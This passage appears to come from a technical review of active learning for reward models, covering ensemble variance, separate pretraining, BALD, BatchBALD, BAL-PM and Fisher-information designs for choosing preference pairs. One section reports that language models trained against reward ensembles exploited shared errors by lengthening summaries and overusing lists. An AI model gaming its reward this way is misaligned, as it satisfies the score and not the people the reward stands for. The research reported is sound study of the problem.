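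They tested the first possibility with an artificial rater whose exact probabilities they knew. They trained one reward model, the oracle, on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels at random from these probabilities and trained an ensemble on a subset of the relabeled pairs. For every pair, they could compare the ensemble's predicted probability with the correct one, which is impossible with a single human label.

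They measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ensemble's probabilities from the oracle's, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. If the oracle gives the first summary an 80% chance, the divergence is 0.13 bits when the ensemble gives it 60% and 1.2 bits when the ensemble gives it 20%. They ranked the pairs by error and by ensemble variance, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs with the highest variance always had the largest errors, and 0 would mean that ranking pairs by variance did not help predict which had larger errors.

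The correlation between ensemble variance and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so variance accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. The correlation rose modestly with the size of the reward model. Training each member on a different resampling of the labels seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not significant.

If ensemble variance and error behave like correlated normal variables, a rank correlation of 0.36 means that, of two random pairs, the one with the higher variance also has the higher error about 62% of the time. At 0.25, the figure is 58%. Under the same assumption, with a correlation of 0.36, the highest-variance pair out of 16 would fall on average at about the 68th percentile for error, compared with the 50th for a random pair. Variance therefore carried some signal that selection could use. Gleave and Irving attribute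 the failure largely to poor uncertainty estimates. The estimates were poor, but a weak signal combined with an insensitive experiment would produce the same null result.

A bigger ensemble might not have fixed this, although Gleave and Irving extrapolate from their curve that thousands of members might be sufficient. If the members' predictions are roughly normal, a variance computed from three members has a typical error as large as the variance itself. With 42 members, the typical error falls to about 22%. The rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may have come mostly from reducing this error. In that case, adding more members built in the same way would mainly give a more precise measurement of the same uninformative variance.

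### Too much shared pretraining, or something else

Gleave and Irving speculated that the estimates were poor because the ensemble members were too similar, all having been fine-tuned from one pretrained model. If every member inherits the same bias in scoring summaries, the bias adds to the error but leaves the variance unchanged, which lowers the correlation between the two. They did not test this by training an ensemble with separately pretrained members. They proposed pretraining several smaller models, or building uncertainty into pretraining in some other way.

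Gleave and Irving leave other explanations open. Summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task compared with open-ended conversation, so random choice may already cover it well. The pool was fixed, and newly written summaries might have made more informative pairs. The pairs in the pool may also have been so similar in value that no rule could have gained much. The oracle test doesn't settle this last question, because it measures whether variance finds the pairs the model gets wrong, and labelling one such pair may not improve the model's predictions on the others. They suggest checking this directly by picking labels greedily according to how much each improves accuracy on held-out data. If even this barely beat random choice, the lack of gain would not be due to the acquisition function.

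They argue that the choice of variance was unlikely to be the whole problem, since it had worked for Christiano and colleagues. But that success came with noise-free labels and small networks trained from scratch, with two layers of 64 units each on the robotics tasks. Variance could still be the wrong score for noisy human judgements of text. Melo and colleagues later attributed the failure to redundancy among the selected pairs.

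### Reward models with separate pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provided the missing comparison a year later in *Helping or Herding?*, which studied a different problem, whether ensembles stop a language model from exploiting the errors of its reward model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. One task used Reddit summaries from the same research project as Gleave and Irving's data, and another used conversations with an assistant.

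The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Eisenstein and colleagues examined how the models differed by sampling several responses to a prompt and recording how often two reward models scored the same response highest. With two responses, this is how often the models agree about a preference pair. The table gives the disagreement rate, one minus the reported agreement.

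| Task | Model size | Disagreement, shared pretraining | Disagreement, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 14.1% | 21.9% |
| Assistant conversations | 220 million | 11.5% | 19.5% |
| Assistant conversations | 770 million | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Assistant conversations | 3 billion | 14.0% | 18.8% |

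Separate pretraining roughly doubled disagreement among the smallest summary models, so Gleave and Irving were right that a shared starting point makes ensemble members more alike. The effect was weaker in the largest models, where separate pretraining raised disagreement by only a third on conversations and a little over half on summaries. With shared pretraining, the largest models also disagreed more than the smaller ones did.

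The relevant figure for double Thompson sampling is how often two ensemble members give their highest scores to different responses among many. With 16 summaries and three-billion-parameter models, this happened 43% of the time when the members shared pretraining and 60% of the time when they were pretrained separately.

More ensemble disagreement helps an acquisition function only if it falls on the pairs worth labeling. Ensemble variance selects pairs by rank, so doubling every pair's variance would not change the selection. Eisenstein and colleagues did not use disagreement to choose which pairs to label, but some of their other results bear on whether it was informative.

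Averaging over ensemble members improved the choice of responses. The single reward model and each ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with an ordinary output from the same language model. At three billion parameters, the pick won 85.3% of the time for the single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with separate pretraining. Averaging helps only to the extent that members make different mistakes, so at least some of the extra disagreement came from errors that the members did not share. The larger reward model had trained on the same preference data, which could have biased it. When a language model without that training judged the responses, the separately pretrained ensemble also did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on conversations.

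For the separately pretrained ensembles, subtracting the standard deviation of the rewards from their mean raised the win rate in one of the six combinations of task and size in the table and lowered it in the other five. The subtraction should have led to better picks if members disagreed more about the responses that the ensemble overrates. This is only indirect evidence about labelling, because it concerns the rewards of single responses and tests only one size of penalty. Still, it suggests that members can disagree more, and improve the average, without their disagreement showing very well where the errors are.

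Some errors were common to every member even with separate pretraining. When the researchers trained language models against the ensembles, summaries grew to about twice their original length and copied more from the post. In the conversations, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to around 50%. Every member rewarded the longer summaries, so selecting by ensemble variance would rarely send them to a rater, although a few labels might correct the mistake. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate in the same way. These outputs came from heavily trained language models, and a fixed pool of ordinary summaries would contain few like them. Shared errors are a bigger risk when a project selects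 among fresh responses from a model still in training.

Separate pretraining is therefore a partial remedy at best, and it takes a lot of compute. Shared pretraining can't be enough on its own to make selection fail, since Dwaracherla and colleagues later found large label savings with small heads on a single frozen network, although they used a simulated rater.

### Other ways to get disagreement

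Ensemble members with the same pretraining can differ a great deal if they are trained to. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fitted eight reward models, all starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, so that the share of models preferring a response matched the share of people who voted for it. The eight models were clearly distinct, but their disagreement is the wrong kind for choosing labels because it represents aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier wedding toast example, half of such an ensemble should prefer the jokes and half the tribute, because raters split that way. The variance would stay high however many labels the project had already collected, so a rule that selects on it would repeat the mistake of predictive entropy.

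In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), reward heads trained on the same data and sharing one network still disagreed on a standard benchmark. The paper takes this as evidence of meaningful variance in the learned preferences. This result doesn't establish whether the heads disagree where they are wrong, which is what the oracle test measured.

*RewardUQ* comes closer to asking whether the uncertainty is any good. It compares four methods on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the two methods that need the most computing stop at 4 billion:

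- An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen network.
- An ensemble of eight members, each with its own small set of added weights in every layer.
- A DPO-trained model that makes 20 predictions, each with a different random part of its final internal state switched off.
- A single linear head with a probability distribution over its weights.

Each method gives every response a reward and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. The ranking score goes up with confident correct predictions and down with confident wrong ones:

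score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that were confident. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right, 350 of them confidently, and 300 wrong, 60 of them confidently (invented numbers). Its score is 350/760 − 60/440, or 0.32. If it were confident about every pair, the score would be 700/760 − 300/440, or 0.24, so indiscriminate confidence costs it something.

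The single linear head scored highest in most settings, but trailed the ensemble of small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The linear head's results matter for the shared-pretraining explanation because it has no members that could be too alike. Its uncertainty about a response is large when the labelled pairs provide little information about responses that the network represents similarly. It relies entirely on one pretrained network and still did well, particularly when that network had already been trained as a reward model. With a good enough starting network, diversity between ensemble members may matter less than Gleave and Irving supposed. Like the small heads, though, the linear head can't detect differences that the frozen network doesn't represent.

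*RewardUQ* included neither fully fine-tuned ensembles like those of Gleave and Irving nor separately pretrained ones, so it can't show which of those is better. Its score also depends on the width of the intervals, which extended two standard deviations either side of the reward for the small heads and the DPO model, but only half a standard deviation for the linear head. Changing that multiplier changes which predictions count as confident, so it could move a method up or down the ranking. It wouldn't change which pairs ensemble variance or BALD selects for labeling, because neither uses the multiplier.

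## BALD in batches on human preference data

A labeling project usually sends raters a few hundred pairs at a time, retrains the reward model on their labels, and then chooses the next batch. BALD assumes a new model after every label. The obvious way to use it in batches, scoring the whole pool once and sending out the highest-scoring pairs, works badly if those pairs are near-copies of one another.

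### Two copies and a different pair

The four ensemble members predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for the Welsh tax question from the earlier example. Suppose the pool also contains a slightly reworded version of that question, for which the members make the same predictions. A third pair compares two explanations of a chess opening, and the members predict 0.85, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.15. The budget covers two labels.

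The tax question and its copy each have a BALD score of 0.53 bits, and the chess pair has 0.39, so a rule that picks the two highest-scoring pairs would label the tax question twice. But the first tax label moves most of the credibility to one half of the ensemble. If the rater picks the first response, members 1 and 2 together have 90% of the credibility, the ensemble gives the first response in the copy an 82% chance of winning, and labeling the copy is then worth only 0.21 bits.

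The chess pair keeps its full value because it separates ensemble members 1 and 3 from members 2 and 4, a split the tax label does not resolve.

| Batch | Sum of BALD scores (bits) | Information from both labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax question and its copy | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Tax question and chess pair | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The error grows with the number of copies. Twenty copies of the tax question have BALD scores that add up to 10.6 bits, but their labels together provide at most 1 bit, since they can only distinguish one half of the ensemble from the other. Ensemble variance has the same flaw.

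Rater noise makes copies less wasteful, because a second label helps check the first. In this example, the second label is worth 40% as much as the first. It would be worth about 6% as much if the members predicted 0.99 and 0.01, and 76% as much if they predicted 0.75 and 0.25, roughly the split in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated rater. Redundancy should therefore be a bigger problem where raters agree than where they are inconsistent.

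The clearest evidence that redundancy can cancel the benefit of BALD comes from images. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) tripled MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by adding two copies of every image, with a little random noise so that the copies weren't identical. With ten labels per batch, BALD did worse than random choice, and it got worse as they added more copies. It also failed to beat random choice on a harder set of letters and digits with no deliberate copies, where it neglected some of the 47 classes. The labels for these images are nearly noise-free, so copies probably hurt BALD more than they would with human preferences.

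### Scoring the batch as a whole

The direct solution is to ask how much all of the batch's labels would reveal together. Kirsch and colleagues call this score BatchBALD. For a batch of b pairs with labels y₁ to y_b, it is

BatchBALD = H(y₁, …, y_b) − (1/M) × Σ_m Σ_i h(p_m,i),

where H is the entropy of the whole combination of labels and p_m,i is member m's prediction for pair i. The second term is easy to compute, because a single reward function treats the labels as independent and their entropies simply add up. The labels aren't independent when the true reward function is unknown, so the first term needs the probability of every possible combination.

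Each preference pair has two possible labels, so a batch of 20 pairs has about a million possible label combinations, and a batch of 300 has 2³⁰⁰, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. Finding the best batch also requires comparing every candidate batch, and a pool of 92,858 pairs contains 4.3 billion batches of two.

Kirsch and colleagues avoid the search by filling the batch greedily. They start with the pair that has the highest BALD score, then repeatedly add the pair that most increases the joint score. In the example, the tax question goes in first. Its copy would then add 0.21 bits and the chess pair 0.39, so the chess pair goes in second. Kirsch and colleagues prove that a batch built this way has at least 63% of the joint score of the best possible batch.

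Greedy filling still requires the joint entropy, which is computed exactly for roughly the first four items and then estimated from 10,000 sampled combinations of labels. With ten ensemble members, a batch of 300 and the pool of 92,858, the method's complexity formula gives about 5.6 trillion basic steps per batch, compared with about 29 million for BALD. A modern graphics processor could handle that many steps, but 10,000 samples are very few when there are 10⁹⁰ combinations.

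A small ensemble also caps the batch score. Ten equally credible members represent only 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which member is right, so no batch can score higher. After a few dozen informative picks, nearly every remaining pair would add almost nothing to the score, and sampling error would largely determine the rest of the batch. A real reward model would still have plenty to learn at that point, but the ensemble is too small to represent the remaining uncertainty.

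BatchBALD worked well at the scale its inventors tested. On ordinary MNIST with batches of ten, it reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labels, against 250 for BALD. On a set of colour photographs, with a network already trained on other images, it needed 1,170 labels, while BALD needed 1,330. Both comparisons are with BALD, so they don't measure the saving over random choice. The largest batches in the MNIST tests had 40 images, and performance was slightly worse at that size, possibly because of noise in the estimates.

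Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, replace the joint score with an approximation that takes much less computing for large batches, and test it on images and text. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) samples labels for the examples already chosen for the batch, so that later choices can take those labels into account. Paired with a score for how much a label would improve predictions, this method was best or tied for best in 99.7% of comparisons with other Bayesian methods, using batches of 20. Taking the highest-scoring examples on the same measure lost at least 40% of the time. Those tests used logistic regression on ordinary classification tasks, so they support the general case against taking the highest-scoring examples but don't show how much it matters for preference pairs.

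### BAL-PM: uncertainty about the pair, diversity among the prompts

Melo and colleagues took a cheaper approach for preference data. Their method, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), keeps the ordinary BALD score for each pair and adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already labelled:

score = BALD(pair) + β × (entropy of the labelled prompts once this one joins them).

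The user sets the fixed weight β. The method is plain BALD when β is zero. At a very high β, it only spreads the labels over different prompts, without using the reward models' predictions.

The BALD part is computed from an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model. The language model processes each prompt and response once, before any selection starts, so retraining the ensemble after each batch is quick even when the language model is very large.

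The entropy part measures how widely the labelled prompts are spread through the language model's feature space. Each prompt is a point in that space, and prompts that the model represents similarly lie close together. The entropy is low if all the labelled prompts are posts about flatmates, because their points form a tight cluster, and higher if the prompts also cover money, illness and dogs.

Computing this entropy exactly would require a formula for the distribution of prompts, which nobody has. BAL-PM instead uses a nearest-neighbour estimator, which judges how crowded a region is by how far one has to go from a point to find its neighbours. Early in a project there are too few labelled prompts for those distances to be reliable, so the method borrows the unlabelled ones:

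1. For each prompt, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, labelled or not.
2. Count how many labelled prompts lie within that distance.
3. Give the prompt a larger bonus if the distance is large, and a smaller one if the count is high.

The first quantity favours unusual prompts, and the second makes the method avoid regions where it already has labels. The calculation doesn't involve anyone's preferences, so it can include unlabelled prompts without further labelling.

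To fill a batch, BAL-PM takes the pair with the highest total score, adds its prompt to the labelled set, updates the neighbour counts and repeats. The BALD scores stay fixed until the labels arrive and the ensemble is retrained. This avoids computing the joint entropy of hundreds of labels.

In the tax and chess example, the copy still has its BALD score of 0.53 after the first pick. Suppose the three prompts started with equal bonuses, and one labelled neighbour cuts the copy's entropy term by 1 (an invented scale). The chess pair's BALD score is only 0.14 bits lower than the copy's, so the chess pair gets the second label whenever β is above 0.14. With a β of 0.05, the copy would get it and the batch would be redundant again.

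So the right β depends on the pool, and a team has to choose it before collecting the labels needed to tell which value works. The team could tune β on an existing dataset and hope that the value also works on the new pool. Testing several values with its own raters would use up some of the labels saved.

The entropy bonus is also a rough substitute for joint information, because it depends only on the prompts. The jumper prompt can supply one pair that compares two sensible answers and another that compares two harmful ones. Their labels may provide quite different information, but once the first pair is labelled, BAL-PM gives the second a low entropy bonus because it has the same prompt. The bonus can also miss redundancy across prompts. If the ensemble is uncertain whether raters prefer long answers, a hundred pairs on different topics might all test that same preference.

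### What the 33% and 68% refer to

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the same pool of Reddit summaries where Gleave and Irving had found no gain. The acquisition functions picked a few hundred pairs at a time. Most experiments used a frozen language model with seven billion parameters, and some used models with 70 and 140 billion.

They measured performance by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label a person actually chose. Unlike accuracy, log-likelihood is lower when a model is overconfident. If two models each rank 75% of pairs correctly, one that always gives its preferred response a probability of 75% has a log-likelihood of −0.56, while one that always gives it 99% has −1.16. Some of the label savings on this measure could therefore come from making the reward model less overconfident rather than better at ranking responses.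 That would help a project that uses the probabilities, but would matter little if the reward model were only used to pick the best of 100 responses.

On held-out Reddit comparisons, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice from the pool. On comparisons of news summaries from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, it needed 68% fewer. If random choice had needed a hypothetical 9,000 labels in each case, BAL-PM would have needed about 6,000 and 2,900.

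All the selected labels came from Reddit, although the paper describes the range of 33% to 68% as covering two human preference datasets. The news comparisons only tested how well the reward model transferred to a different kind of text. The 68% saving on news is a good reason to consider diverse selection when a reward model has to work on material unlike its training pool. The 33% saving on Reddit is more relevant to a project whose future prompts will resemble its pool.

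The paper does not give the log-likelihood at which either saving applies, and savings are least reliable when measured where the learning curves are flat. The news test set is also much smaller than the Reddit one, so the sampling error of an average is nearly five times as large. Using the same test pairs for both methods cancels part of this error, but the 68% saving on news is still less certain than the saving on Reddit.

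Neither figure counts the labels used for validation. The experiments used a further 33,083 labelled Reddit comparisons to decide when to stop training. Random selection used the same set, so the comparison was fair, but a new project would not have one. Labelling even 2,000 comparisons for validation would reduce the percentage saved. In the example with 9,000 labels, the total would fall from 11,000 to 8,000, a saving of 27%.

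### How much of the gain is diversity?

Plain BALD, which fills each batch with the highest-scoring pairs, did no better than random choice on the Reddit test. This agrees with Gleave and Irving's result for ensemble variance, although the reward models were quite different. On the news test, BALD beat random choice, but BAL-PM did better as the number of labels grew.

BAL-PM and plain BALD use the same ensemble and the same uncertainty score, so the entropy term must account for the difference between them, which on Reddit is the entire 33%. BAL-PM also covered distinct posts faster than BALD or random choice, as one would expect from its formula. Many posts in the pool have several comparisons, so a rule that scores pairs separately can easily fill a batch with pairs from relatively few posts.

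Diversity alone might not have saved 33%. The uncertainty score may be useless by itself, because of the copies, but useful once something else removes them. Melo and colleagues tested this by dropping the BALD term and keeping the entropy term, but they don't give a number in the text for how much of the saving remains. For anyone planning a labelling project, this is the most important gap in the paper. If diversity alone achieves most of the saving, the project can do without the ensemble and choose all of its prompts before hiring any raters.

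They also compared BAL-PM with the simpler remedy of adding randomness to BALD. These methods draw pairs at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of taking the top scorers. A cluster of copies then gets only some of the labels. BAL-PM outperformed these methods too, which suggests that loosening the ranking isn't enough and that it matters where the labels go.

Melo and colleagues' BALD result fits their view that earlier attempts failed because of redundancy, but redundancy less clearly explains Gleave and Irving's 2022 experiment. Gleave and Irving chose each pair to label from 16 drawn at random, so over 4,096 labels a given pair had only about a 50% chance of being a candidate, which would have roughly halved the number of redundant copies available to select. They also fine-tuned whole networks and measured accuracy, and they found only a weak correlation between variance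 and error, a separate problem that a diversity bonus would not fix. Adding an entropy bonus to their selection rule, and changing nothing else, would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Selecting for diversity without an ensemble

Other methods spread labels out without an uncertainty estimate, and *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) includes two of them in a comparison of eight selection rules for reward models.

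The first represents each pair as a vector, the difference between the features of its two responses. It then looks for the batch whose vectors point in the most varied directions, measured by the determinant of the sum of their outer products. For two vectors with two features each, this determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. Suppose the tax question has the vector (1, 0), its copy (1, 0.1) and the chess pair (0, 1). The tax question and its copy span a thin parallelogram, with a determinant of 0.01. The tax question and the chess pair span a square, with a determinant of 1, so the rule chooses them.

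Unlike the entropy term in BAL-PM, this rule takes account of the responses, so two pairs with the same prompt can both be worth labelling if their responses differ in different ways. But it favours long vectors, which come from pairs whose responses are very unlike each other, and in many of those pairs one response is obviously worse. Since the rule doesn't use the reward model's predictions, it will select some pairs whose labels are easy to guess.

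The second is a coreset method, which looks for a small subset of pairs such that a model trained on the subset would closely match one trained on the entire pool. Because the subset is meant to represent the whole pool, the method should be less likely to select outliers. An entropy bonus tends to favour them, since a garbled or very odd prompt has few neighbours. Odd prompts might partly explain why BAL-PM did so well on news articles, if they exposed the reward model to a wider range of text, but nobody has tested this.

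Shen and colleagues tested these rules and BatchBALD on two datasets, using three language models of two to eight billion parameters, but did not include BAL-PM. Zhao and Jun (2026) also left it out of *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, which compares their own selection rules with existing ones on real preference data. Searches of the 2025 and 2026 literature found no independent replication of BAL-PM and no comparison that includes it. The 33% and 68% figures therefore come from one research group's experiments with one pool of Reddit summaries.

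## Fisher-information designs for a reward model

The main proposal in *Reviving The Classics* considers both how predictable each label is and how varied the pairs are. Shen and colleagues treat the last layer of the reward model as a small statistical problem with a few dozen unknown weights, and pick the pairs whose labels would narrow down those weights the most. The method comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take.

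### The information in one pair

A reward model's last layer multiplies each feature that the network computes by a weight and adds up the results. If the features stay fixed, the reward of a response is φ · β, where φ is its list of features and β is the list of weights. The predicted chance that the first response wins then depends only on x, the first response's features minus the second's:

p = σ(x · β).

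This is logistic regression with x as the input. The label y is 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 if they pick the second. The gradient of the label's log-probability with respect to the weights is (y − p)x, so a label changes the weights only along x.

Fisher information is the average square of this gradient over the two possible labels. For a list of numbers, the square is the outer product xxᵀ, a grid containing the product of every two entries. The factor (y − p)² equals (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages to p(1 − p). So

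information in one pair = p(1 − p) × xxᵀ.

Information from separate labels adds up. With enough labels, the inverse of the total is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

The first factor is the variance of the label, which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. The second grows with the square of the difference in features. Comparing two identical responses gives no information, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) points out, even though nobody can predict which one the rater will pick.

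The formula needs p, which depends on the weights that the labels are supposed to reveal. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, meaning that it is best only if the assumed weights are right. Shen and colleagues plug in the current reward model's prediction, so an overconfident model will give low scores to pairs on which it is confidently wrong. *Optimal 2ᴷ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) simplifies the problem by assuming that all the weights are zero. Every p is then 0.5, and the label-variance factor no longer affects the choice.

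### Near-ties and contrasts in two dimensions

Suppose the only two features are accuracy and warmth, with current weights of 2 and 1. The table shows four invented pairs. Its last column gives the information summed over both features, which is p(1 − p) times the squared length of x.

| Pair | Difference (accuracy, warmth) | Reward difference | p | p(1 − p) | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
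| Almost identical | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.244 | 0.005 |
| More accurate, equally warm | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Far better on both | (2, 2) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.020 |
| More accurate but colder | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The almost identical pair has close to even odds, but its responses differ so little that either outcome would give little information about the weights. The third pair has a large difference in features, but its outcome is almost certain in advance. The last pair is far more informative than either because its large feature differences cancel out in the reward, which leaves the outcome uncertain.

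If responses differ only in accuracy, no other difference can offset that one, so increasing one factor decreases the other. In this case, information peaks at a reward difference of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. At a difference of 0.1 or 10, it is about 1% of the peak or less. This is why Shen and colleagues recommend pairs with moderate reward differences rather than pairs with nearly equal rewards.

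Near-ties also reveal little about the overall scale of the weights. Labels on the last pair help test whether one unit of accuracy is worth two units of warmth, but they can't distinguish weights of 2 and 1 from weights of 4 and 2, since both predict 0.5. Labels on the second pair can, because the smaller weights predict 0.88 and the larger ones 0.98. The scale affects how confident the reward model is, but not how it ranks any two responses.

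### The determinant of a batch

Ranking pairs by total information would fill a batch with copies of the last pair. Shen and colleagues instead add up the information matrices of all the pairs in a batch and maximise the determinant of the sum, which is called a D-optimal design. With two weights, the weight values still plausible after labelling form an ellipse, and quadrupling the determinant halves its area. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) uses the same criterion to choose both the rater and the pair to label.

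For two pairs and two features, the determinant equals the product of the pairs' p(1 − p) values times the squared area of the parallelogram that their differences span. Here is what happens when each of the other pairs joins the accurate-but-colder one:

| Second pair in the batch | Squared area | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same pair | 0 | 0 |
| Almost identical | 0.09 | 0.006 |
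| Far better on both | 36 | 0.022 |
| More accurate, equally warm | 4 | 0.105 |

The Fisher-information rule adds the pair with a moderate gap, whereas a rule based only on area would add the pair whose label is almost certain. The Fisher-information determinant is also zero for any batch containing only exact ties, because such a batch provides no information about the overall scale of the weights.

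The determinant is closely related to BALD. If the uncertainty about the weights is roughly Gaussian, its entropy is half the logarithm of the covariance determinant, plus a constant. Let A be the information from earlier labels and any prior assumptions. The expected information gain from a batch is then

½ log₂ [det(A + information in the batch) / det(A)] bits.

Shen and colleagues' "past-aware" design maximises this quantity. Their basic version leaves out A, so it can request labels for directions that earlier batches already covered. For a single pair, the gain is ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v), where v is the variance of the pair's reward difference across the weights that remain plausible. When v is small, this is approximately p(1 − p)v / (2 ln 2), which matches the earlier approximation of BALD from ensemble variance. The past-aware design is therefore close to BALD applied to the last layer,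 but it uses a formula instead of an ensemble and scores the batch jointly.

Checking every possible batch of 500 from 20,000 candidates is impossible, so Shen and colleagues start as if the rater were going to label every candidate. They then calculate how much the determinant would fall if each pair in turn counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it again scores pairs separately, so two copies always get the same score. The method still gives some protection against copies, because a direction shared by many candidates adds less to each one's score. If twenty copies were the only pairs covering a direction, each would get a twentieth of the score that a single pair would get there.

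### Tests with a simulated rater

Shen and colleagues used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and three open-weight language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. Public reward models supplied all the labels and served as the ground truth in the tests. The reward model being trained was a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units, which took frozen embeddings of the prompt and response as input.

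In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, then gave the selection rules 20,000 random pairs to choose from. Each rule picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs, depending on the run, and the researchers retrained the whole reward model on the enlarged dataset. Random selection used the same kind of candidate set. They then measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was.

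Both determinant designs did better than random choice, predictive entropy, the largest reward margin, the unweighted determinant, the coreset method and BatchBALD, and they varied less between runs. The paper presents these results as learning curves over five runs and doesn't report a label saving, so they can't be compared directly with BAL-PM's 33%. The savings could be calculated from the code and embeddings released with the conference version, *Active Reward Modeling* (2025).

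The designs worked better in small batches with frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. BatchBALD may have performed poorly partly because the batches were large, since even the smallest was three times the size of the largest in its original MNIST tests. Shen and colleagues suggest that their method also had an advantage because it uses a single best estimate of the earlier layers, whereas a fully Bayesian method must also represent uncertainty about them, which adds a possible source of error.

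They also tried comparing responses to different prompts. In most cases this improved learning for every rule, and predictive entropy gained the most. The two-feature example suggests this is because near-ties within a prompt are often between similar responses, while responses to different prompts can have similar rewards and very different features. A reward model can compare an answer about wool with an answer about council tax because it scores both, though it is less clear how a person should compare them. Shen and colleagues argue that such comparisons make sense if people's judgements follow a single reward scale across prompts, but their simulated raters satisfy that condition by construction.

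A determinant design can lose its advantage once random labels cover all of the features. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) tested a greedy version outside language modelling and found that it beat random choice on several datasets. But on one dataset with only ten features, it was ahead only for batches of fewer than 100 comparisons. Random labels would take longer to cover a last layer with 64 weights, but the advantage could disappear there too. The remaining errors may then come mostly from the earlier layers, which the Fisher-information formula treats as fixed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative embeddings.

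### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that a determinant design optimizes the wrong objective, because it reduces uncertainty about all of the weights, while their goal is only to predict the preferred response in every pair. Their paper, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, was earlier titled *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*.

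For that goal, the position of a confidence interval matters as well as its width. Suppose the estimated reward difference for one pair is 3, give or take 2. The whole interval is above zero, which favours the first response, so the pair needs no more labels. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5. Its interval is a quarter as wide, but it includes zero, so the preferred response is still in doubt.

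Their greedy rule scores a pair by the half-width of its interval minus the size of its estimated reward difference. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the second gets the label. The rule doesn't always choose the closest tie. A pair with an estimated difference of zero, give or take 0.1, scores only 0.1 because earlier labels have narrowed its interval.

The label guarantee applies to a more elaborate algorithm, which proceeds in rounds and concentrates on pairs whose preferred response is still uncertain. It assumes that:

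- The true preferences follow a linear model on known, fixed features.
- No pair is an exact tie.
- The researcher knows a lower limit on p(1 − p) across the pairs.

Under these assumptions, the algorithm gets every pair right with a probability that the researcher chooses in advance. A pair's difficulty is the variance of its estimated reward difference divided by the square of its true difference. The main term in the bound on the number of labels is the difficulty of the hardest pair when the labels are divided among the pairs in the best possible way, multiplied by logarithmic factors. Other terms cover the warm-up and the conditions that make the confidence intervals valid. The bound is "instance-dependent" because it is smaller for a pool of clear preferences than for one with very close calls. Zhao and Jun also prove that any algorithm with the same guarantee needs a number of labels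 at least proportional to this same hardest-pair difficulty, with a factor that shrinks as the most lopsided pairs become more predictable.

They illustrate the possible saving with d pairs that share no features. All but one have a true reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference, ε. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest interval divides its labels almost equally among the pairs, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 64 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the greedy rule needs roughly one-fortieth as many labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real pairs share many features, so a label on one also helps with others and the saving should be smaller.

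The guarantee is little help in setting a labeling budget. For a problem with 100 pairs and 15 features, like Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, the formula requires around six million warm-up labels if the algorithm is allowed to fail 5% of the time, while the practical version they ran used 75. The theoretical algorithm also collects a fresh set of labels at the end, because its confidence intervals are not valid for labels chosen in response to earlier ones.

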